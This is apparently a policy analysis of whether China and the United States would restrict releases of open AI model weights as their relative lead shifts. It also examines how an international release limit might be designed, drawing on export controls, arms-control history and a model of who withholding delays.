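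Solar power shows what China restricts in calmer conditions. It never restricted panel exports, but its draft export list of October 2026 covers 12 technologies for making polysilicon, wafers and cells, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for perovskite cells, a promising newer type in which Chinese companies lead. A solar executive told Global Times that the government had not restricted mature manufacturing methods. China had dominated the industry for more than a decade before the draft, so it didn't restrict solar technology soon after taking the lead.

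### Weights are partly a product and partly a machine

Selling looms to foreigners, unlike selling them cloth, teaches them to weave. Model weights are harder to classify because their role depends on who uses them. A hospital that uses a model to summarize records is using a finished product. Another laboratory can use the weights more like a machine, by training them further, generating as much training data as it likes, and having the model help write code for its successor. But the weights alone are not enough to build the next version.

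A closed service is closer to selling cloth, though distillation lets a determined customer reconstruct part of the loom from it.

China's draft rules make much the same distinction between using a model online and installing it abroad, but they would almost automatically license the publication of a model's weights, which lets anyone install it. If China led in AI and treated models the way it treats solar cells, officials would probably make that license harder to get.

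DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at models near the top of the rankings. Such controls could cover China's newest models and be lifted from each one as it aged, which is roughly how China treats solar technology.

### If China takes a clear lead

A Chinese laboratory with a year's lead over everyone else would have the most to gain from closing its models if, like Moonshot, it sold little else. But it would still be short of chips, and many foreign customers wouldn't trust it. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API," meaning its paid online service. A big enough lead would win over some of these customers. But a bank that won't send its records to Beijing to use a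 slightly weaker model might not do so for the best one either, though it might run that model on its own servers. The laboratory could therefore prefer to keep releasing its weights and charge the companies that host the model, as Moonshot began to do with K3.

Alibaba would like to be the only cloud company offering the world's best model. Chinese chip makers would lose less than one might expect if laboratories stopped releasing weights openly, because they could tune their chips just as well to weights that a laboratory shared only inside China.

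If China led, its security agencies would have the strongest new reason to object to publication. An engineer at Z.ai told Jamestown's analysts that releasing weights changed little for China's security, because most people couldn't run the model on a large scale and the United States, which could, already had better ones. With China ahead, the United States would no longer have better models. The United States, China's main rival, also has several times China's computing capacity, so it could run more copies of a published Chinese model than China could and would benefit most from its release.

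Closed models would be less useful to Chinese diplomats. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them, which he thinks is more persuasive than promoting the standards alone. A closed model could still spread standards this way, but the countries using it would know that Beijing could switch it off.

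Only the laboratory or the Ministry of Commerce could stop a release. The laboratory could decide not to publish. The ministry, which had discussed limits with companies that summer, could refuse a license or informally ask the laboratory not to publish. Others, such as Alibaba and the foreign ministry, could only lobby or complain. I think China would most likely withhold its newest general-purpose models and keep publishing older and smaller ones.

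### If the United States widens its lead

A larger American lead would affect the best American models less than the models just below them, because the best ones are already closed.

Suppose the American frontier is 18 months ahead of China's best model. Meta or Amazon could then publish a model a year behind the frontier that was still six months ahead of anything Chinese. Washington could supply the world's best open model without giving away its best technology, which it can't easily do when the two countries are close. But the release would move Chinese laboratories forward by up to six months, so the security agencies might oppose a release that commerce officials and diplomats liked.

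Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if fewer free models competed with theirs. Nvidia would probably lose, even if the same amount of AI ran on its chips, because it would be selling to a few huge customers that could bargain harder or design their own chips. Amazon and Google would make money either way, because their cloud businesses rent out machines to run open models and both companies have invested in Anthropic.

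The US government has already shown how quickly it can act. Its June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos was an "is-informed letter," which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown, the order covered both the models and access to them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted shortly afterward that the government had not published the letter. Officials could try sending a similar letter to a company that was about to publish weights, but it isn't clear that courts would allow it. They also have no standing rule to fall back on, because the Trump administration dropped the January 2025 rule, which exempted published weights anyway.

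If the United States had a decisive lead, its diplomats would have more to offer, because foreign governments would need American models more. They would also have more to explain, because those governments would remember suddenly losing access to two of the models in June. Some governments would accept a weaker Chinese model to avoid that risk. This would give China more reason to keep its models open, and its laboratories would give up little advantage by publishing them. Chinese openness therefore looks most secure if the American lead is wide.

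### If the two stay close

If neither country pulls ahead, whichever one stops releasing open weights first will lose some customers to the other. Companies would mostly profit from short leads by selling access to a new model for a few weeks or months before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited twelve days before publishing K3.1 Pro, and Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for up to about three months.

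Cloud and chip companies would benefit from continued open releases because they could sell the computing needed to run good free models. Diplomats in both countries would also benefit because they could offer these models to poorer countries. Trivium China (2026) expects Beijing to press its advantage in open models for as long as it can, although it also thinks stronger controls on releases are possible.

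Security agencies would become less comfortable with open releases every year, because even if the gap stayed at about three months, the open-weight models of 2028 would be much more capable than those of 2026. An agency might decide that a model was too dangerous to publish whether or not a foreign one was better. But a ban in one country would do limited good while the other was still publishing, and companies would press that argument hard. Either government would probably overrule them only after a serious attack.

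A change of policy would also be most informative in this case, because if China restricted open weights while its rank stayed the same, taking the lead could not be the reason.

### Why closing might be partial, or not happen

A leading developer that wants to close its models can't make its competitors do the same. Developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Most are far from the frontier, but it takes only one strong competitor to keep capable open models available. Competition can also lead a closed company to release its weights. Baidu had kept its models closed but then began releasing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI.

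The Chinese laboratories have also learned from one another's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this to a study group. The leading laboratory could stop releasing its models and still learn from the others' releases, at least until the others stopped too.

Customers may leave a developer that stops publishing weights. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific papers and found about 157,000 that used language models in their research. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen reached 22.0%. Meta had not kept Llama competitive, and it withheld Muse Spark's weights in spring 2026.

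That doesn't prove that individual researchers switched. The study compares different papers in different years, and Chinese institutions produced about a quarter of the single-family papers in 2026. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Researchers also start new projects often, so they can change models more easily than a company with a finished product can. Still, Llama lost its position as the standard open model within two years.

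Kotasthane and colleagues note that closing is riskier for AI than for solar panels. A panel keeps producing electricity whatever its maker does next, but a model's users expect updates and have reason to leave early if they think the next version will be closed.

Public commitments are a weaker obstacle. In January 2025 China's Commerce Ministry said it "firmly opposes" new American controls on AI exports, including model parameters, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). Twenty-one months later the same ministry proposed export licenses for Chinese AI, though it could point out that its own rules were narrower. Breaking a promise to a named partner, such as an African government that had built its health service on a Chinese AI model, would be harder to justify.

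### Ways to close partway

A developer or government that wants to keep some of the benefits of openness has several options.

- **Delay.** If rivals need only four months to catch up, publishing a model after six gives away almost nothing. If they need two years, it gives away most of the lead, so a leader would want longer delays as its lead grew.
- **A capability cutoff.** Models above some size or test score need a license, and weaker ones stay free. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a list based on danger instead, which would bar publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find software vulnerabilities.
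- **Missing parts.** If a developer publishes a model without the tools that let it act, outsiders can often rebuild them. The components that process images and the results of specialized training are harder to replace.
- **Access by country.** Better terms for friendly governments can't work with published weights, since anyone can pass on a copy, so they have to involve online services, private contracts or technical help. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that members of China's new AI organization might get computing partnerships and help with adapting models.

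A country could set a fixed cutoff for releasing models or one that moves with the frontier, and its choice would be good evidence of its motive. A fixed cutoff based on danger would cover more models every year, because a model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safe when a better one appears. A moving cutoff would allow each model's release once it fell far enough behind the frontier. That makes sense for protecting a commercial or national lead, but it offers little protection against terrorists, who could wait for the release.

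### What would tell the explanations apart

A government that closed its models to protect its companies would also talk about security, so official statements don't show which motive was behind the decision. Better evidence would come from cases in which a country's rank in AI, its companies' income and the danger of its models don't change together. If China led in low-risk models, such as those for translation or inspecting factory parts, and withheld those too, danger would be a poor explanation. Rank would be a poor explanation if China withheld only models that were good at hacking while it was still behind.

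Conviction is the hardest explanation to test, because it predicts different behavior from the others only when a developer has a lot to lose by being open. It would be very good evidence of conviction if a company published a model a year ahead of all its rivals' models, with no large cloud business and no payments from hosts. Different explanations can also be true of different parties at the same time, since a laboratory may care about revenue while a ministry cares about security.

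| Explanation | If a party takes a decisive lead | If the two countries stay close | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | It withholds its best models, including harmless ones | Little change | A former leader starts publishing again after it falls behind |
| Revenue | It closes if it can serve customers itself, and stays open if hosts pay or other products profit | Companies change policy as costs and income change | Policy changes after a company gets more chips or better hosting contracts, with its rank unchanged |
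| Security | It withholds dangerous models and publishes the rest | Restrictions grow as models become more capable | A follower withholds a dangerous model that it could have sold or published |
| Conviction | It keeps publishing its best models | It keeps publishing its best models | A leader publishes at a large and obvious cost to itself |

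## What changing positions mean for international release limits

A country that stops sharing its best AI models hasn't necessarily moved closer to an international agreement. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in October Beijing proposed export licenses for some AI technology. Neither government asked the other to accept the same restriction or offered anything in exchange for doing so.

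### Denial and shared limits

A country practices denial when it keeps a model for its own companies and army and decides which foreigners may use it. Under a shared release limit, both countries stop publishing the weights of models above some level, including their own companies' models. The two policies can look identical from outside because the weights stay private in both cases.

Once a rival builds an equally good model, a country that limited releases only to keep its advantage has little left to protect, and may publish its own model to take the rival's customers. But a country that limited releases because it was worried about terrorists or accidents still has the same reason to hold back.

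The June order had elements of both denial and misuse prevention. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described it as a response to a hacking incident linked to China, which suggests that it was meant to deny China access. But the government withdrew the order after Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests that officials were also worried about misuse.

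Withholding weights could still reduce what a country gives up by joining an agreement. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and stopped publishing to make money, Beijing would give up almost nothing by promising to keep such weights private. But if China later fell behind, its laboratories would want to publish again, and keeping the promise would mean stopping them.

### Who pays for a limit

A release limit lets both countries keep building and using stronger models. It mainly stops the follower from undercutting the leader with a free substitute. In December 2026 the best American models were already closed, so Anthropic would have lost very little from a limit on releasing the strongest weights, while Moonshot would have had to give up the way it wins most of its customers. In the invented example where the leader's price falls from 40 to 15 when a follower publishes its weights, a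 limit would let the leader keep charging 40. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a limit as a way to keep China in its current rank, even if the American negotiators cared only about safety.

China has objected to a limit on these grounds before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, about a year away from its first bomb, called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers. It tested its bomb in October 1964. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was much easier for it to accept because the treaty lets only five countries have nuclear weapons and China is one of them.

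Similar suspicion preceded the 2026 AI talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did little to reassure them in November, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

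A cap on how powerful a model anyone may train would hold back the leader first and give the follower time to catch up, while a limit on which models anyone may release mostly restricts the follower. We therefore expect a follower to prefer limits on training and a leader to prefer limits on release.

This may help explain why Xi Jinping, whose country is behind, has called for safeguards while Donald Trump, whose country is ahead, has resisted them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Preserving a lead is a good reason to oppose a cap on training, but a poor reason to oppose a release limit. American resistance to a release limit probably comes more from companies that profit from open models and officials who dislike regulation.

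### Promises that a new follower would want to break

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have good reason to break and that no world government can enforce. For instance, a rising power may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength. Its rival knows that circumstances will change, and may prefer to fight while it is still stronger.

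A release limit creates a version of this problem without a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit gives each country extra safety worth 6 a year. The follower loses 10 a year in customers and influence, while the leader gains another 4 because it no longer faces a free rival. Compared with no limit, the follower is 4 a year worse off and the leader is 10 a year better off.

If China signed while it was behind, the limit would start hurting it at once. In return, the United States would promise to respect the limit in any later period when China was ahead. But once behind, the United States would itself be losing 4 a year, and releasing free models would be an obvious way to weaken China's position. Chinese officials can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign. American officials, in turn, worry that China might sign expecting to overtake the United States, then start publishing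 again when it didn't.

Hidden cheating, the usual worry in arms control, is less of a problem with published weights because everyone can see them. A government could arrange a "leak" and blame thieves, but other countries would still know that the weights were out. The bigger problem is that nobody can reverse a breach. If one country publishes a dangerous model, the other can retaliate by publishing its own, but that would make both less safe.

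### Not knowing who will be ahead

Oran Young, who studies international environmental agreements, drew the opposite lesson from uncertainty in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989). He argued that countries have more reason to accept a rule that is fair to everybody when they don't know how it will affect them in the future. Young called this a "veil of uncertainty," a term from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. It resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it, except that Young's countries know who they are and are unsure only of their future position.

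With the same invented numbers, a country that expects to lead half the time gains 10 in years when it leads and loses 4 in years when it trails, for an average gain of 3 a year. It still gains slightly on average if it expects to lead in only three years out of ten. A country that is behind also has some reason to keep its word if it expects to lead again soon, because it would then benefit from the limit. If it expected to trail forever, it would do better to publish its model weights.

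A gap of a few months does not by itself create this kind of uncertainty, because a gap can be short and stable. Chinese developers have been months behind the overall frontier for years without passing it. The United States also has far more computing capacity, and Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. An American official who looked only at the next two years would probably expect the United States to stay ahead.

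But the gap has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Its 2025 estimate was six to ten months. A strong Chinese model released during a quiet period for American laboratories could briefly rank first. The ranking over ten years is much harder to predict, especially if AI systems do a growing share of the research.

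Young's argument therefore works best for a long agreement. But Fearon later argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long agreement is harder to negotiate, because each side has to live with the terms for longer and so holds out for better ones. The uncertainty also has to be mutual. If both sides expect the Americans to lead forever, the Chinese have no reason to sign. The months-long gap probably creates enough uncertainty to make a deal conceivable, but not likely.

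### A limit that arrives late

Suppose the leader's closed model reaches a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, in month 0. A follower that is six months behind publishes a model with the same capability in month 6. The two governments agree on a release limit in month 9. Without the limit, the follower would have published another model every six months.

| Month | Best free model without a limit | Best free model with the limit |
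|---|---|---|
| 6 | As good as the leader's in month 0 | As good as the leader's in month 0 |
| 12 | As good as the leader's in month 6 | As good as the leader's in month 0 |
| 18 | As good as the leader's in month 12 | As good as the leader's in month 0 |
| 24 | As good as the leader's in month 18 | As good as the leader's in month 0 |

The limit comes too late for the first dangerous model, since nobody can recall its weights, but by month 24 it still keeps up to 18 months of further progress from being released. The real figure would be smaller, because outsiders would keep improving the published model with extra training and better tools. The governments would also have to set the limit above the level already published, since otherwise they would be banning models no more capable than one anyone could already download.

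A limit that comes too late for one danger may still come in time for another. If the leader's models first become able to help make a biological weapon in month 12, the follower would, without the limit, publish a similar model in month 18. By then the limit would have been in force for nine months.

To stop the release in month 6, the governments would have had to agree within six months of discovering the danger, which is very fast for diplomacy. A two-year gap would give them more time, but it would also make the ranking more certain and the follower less willing to sign. With a gap of a few weeks, both sides might be unsure enough of the ranking to want a fair rule, but they would have almost no time to write one. The best solution is to agree before month 0.

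Waiting may appeal to the follower, though, since it can watch the leader run into dangers first. Webster adds that Chinese officials could learn from the American response, which might make them confident enough to keep publishing model weights once developers had fixed the specific problem. That gives the follower less reason to agree to limits in advance.

This works only if the leader reveals what it has found. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, but a laboratory or security agency could keep a similar discovery to itself. It also works only while the country publishing weights is behind. In the timeline, a leader that published its weights would release the dangerous capability in month 0 instead of month 6. A limit would therefore matter most if a country that still published its best models took the lead.

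### Whom withholding delays

The timeline treats everyone outside the leading laboratory alike, but some of them would get the capability sooner than others. Commey's paper builds a mathematical model of this difference. It compares three groups:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, who can steal weights, distill a closed model or buy access through intermediaries
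- opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is free and easy
- defenders, such as the many small organizations that maintain software, who often lack these other routes

If a laboratory withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each get an adequate substitute after a random wait. The model assumes a constant rate *λ* for each group, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

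*e*^(−*λt*)

At these rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack such a model after a year. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it increases defenders' expected ability more than adversaries'. Withholding it gives adversaries a head start whenever they acquire such models at a higher rate than defenders do.

The laboratory may still have reason not to publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release, and nobody can take the weights back. Commey compares four policies, accounting for both drawbacks and for the benefits of wider access. Under the illustrative values, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it after about 1.7 years. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent controlled access and then release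 with few safeguards. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they deter some casual misuse.

Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs over 2,048 combinations:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then release | 31.3% |
| Permanent controlled access | 18.3% |
| Release with few safeguards | 6.8% |

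Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It also did much better when opportunistic misuse was costly. The analysis is useful for identifying the quantities a government would need to measure, most of which nobody has measured.

The model covers one laboratory's decision and counts foreign releases in the rates at which adversaries and defenders find substitutes. An international limit would lower those rates. If foreign open-weight models contribute 0.5 per year to each group's rate and a limit removes them, the adversaries' average wait grows from about 1.1 years to 2.2, and the defenders' from 1.4 years to 5. The limit delays adversaries much more than one laboratory could by acting alone, but it delays defenders even more because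 they depended on legal downloads. Any serious release limit should therefore include a way for defenders to use the withheld models.

If a rival government already has an adequate substitute, withholding an AI model doesn't reduce what that government can do, though it may still keep the model from criminals. So as China and the United States get closer in AI capability, each has less reason to withhold models from the other, but still has reason to withhold them from everyone else. A shared limit on releases fits that situation better than each country trying to deny models to the other.

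### Designs that might survive a change of leader

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither had any there to give up, so the rule favored neither side. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on publishing models above a threshold that neither China nor the United States has reached, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The threshold would have to stay fixed as the frontier advances.

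It is probably too late for such a threshold on hacking, at least at the level of Mythos, but there may still be time for one on biology. The main difficulty is that each side knows more about its own unreleased models than about the other's. The side that is ahead could propose a threshold that it knows its rival is about to reach. The two sides have not even settled the definitions. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that they might try to agree on what counts as a frontier model.

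**Matching domestic rules.** Each country could also pass its own release rule and keep it for as long as the other does. The bills in Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models, and China's draft export licenses, could both become rules of this kind. Matching rules would not need the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. Each rule would also have domestic supporters and an agency to run it, which might keep it in force after a change of leader. America's 1891 copyright law was conditional in much the same way.

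Either government could still weaken its rule quietly. Chinese officials could approve nearly every license or almost none, and outsiders might struggle to tell which. An American president could decline to enforce the law, as the Trump administration did with the export rule it inherited in 2025.

A country could promise to give the other some weeks' advance notice before one of its companies published the weights of a powerful model. The promise wouldn't itself limit releases, so the country that was behind would lose little by making it, and both would want the warning regardless of which was ahead. Moonshot already gives informal notice by launching models as services before publishing their weights. It published the weights of K3 eleven days after launch and those of K3.1 Pro twelve days after.

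Twelve days is not long enough to do much with. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the adversaries' rate and *τ* is the length of the warning in years. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take about five months on average. Twelve days' notice then gives them a chance of about 8%, three months gives 42%, and six months gives 60%. They would also need to use the model during that time, so a bare announcement would help much less.

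**Expiry and review.** A country may be more willing to sign an agreement if it can leave when its position changes. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of large warships for every five tons allowed to Britain and the United States each. By the 1930s it wanted equality, so it gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The exit clause may have helped persuade Japan to sign, but it also let Japan leave when the limit mattered most to the other signatories.

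Expiry poses an extra problem for a release limit, because developers could publish everything they had held back that same day. It would be safer to let the general agreement expire but keep the bans on particular dangerous models until both sides agreed to lift them. Reviews could be prompted by events as well as scheduled in advance. Commey suggests reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, computing costs fall sharply, or defenders fail to put promised protections in place.

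| Design | If the leader changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold neither side has reached | The same rule applies to the new follower | Each side hides how close it is |
| Matching domestic rules | Each rule lasts if it has support at home | Quiet changes in enforcement |
| Advance notice | Both sides still want the warning | It doesn't stop a release |
| Expiry and review | The losing side can renegotiate | The losing side can also leave |

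Advance notice is the easiest of these to agree on and the most likely to last, but it would do the least. Fixed thresholds written into matching domestic rules, supplemented by notice and reviews, would do more. An early expiry date would make signing easier but weaken Young's argument, since countries can predict their rank over two years much better than over twenty.

### Where the talks stand

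China has been building its own international body. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair," which doesn't commit members to limits on releasing model weights. China's partners come mainly from the Global South, so even a strict WAICO rule wouldn't cover American laboratories.

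Talks between the two governments grew out of their presidents' 2023 meeting in San Francisco, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Americans sent technical experts to that round, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize relations, whereas the Americans saw them as a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

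The two sides revived the idea at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On September 20, in New York, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The next round of talks was due in November.

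Before the Shenzhen summit that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the announced agenda has come to a release limit. If both governments used similar tests, they could later agree on a threshold for release, but sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to withhold a model that fails. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule covers only military use and wouldn't limit which models either country releases.

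Public statements also don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to test models, define thresholds and follow through. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, says China has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics.

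Neither government's stated position includes an international limit on publishing weights. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American testing framework exempts open models. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities, and Xi repeated the case for openness in July. Brookings lists the treatment of open-source models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle.

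Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.
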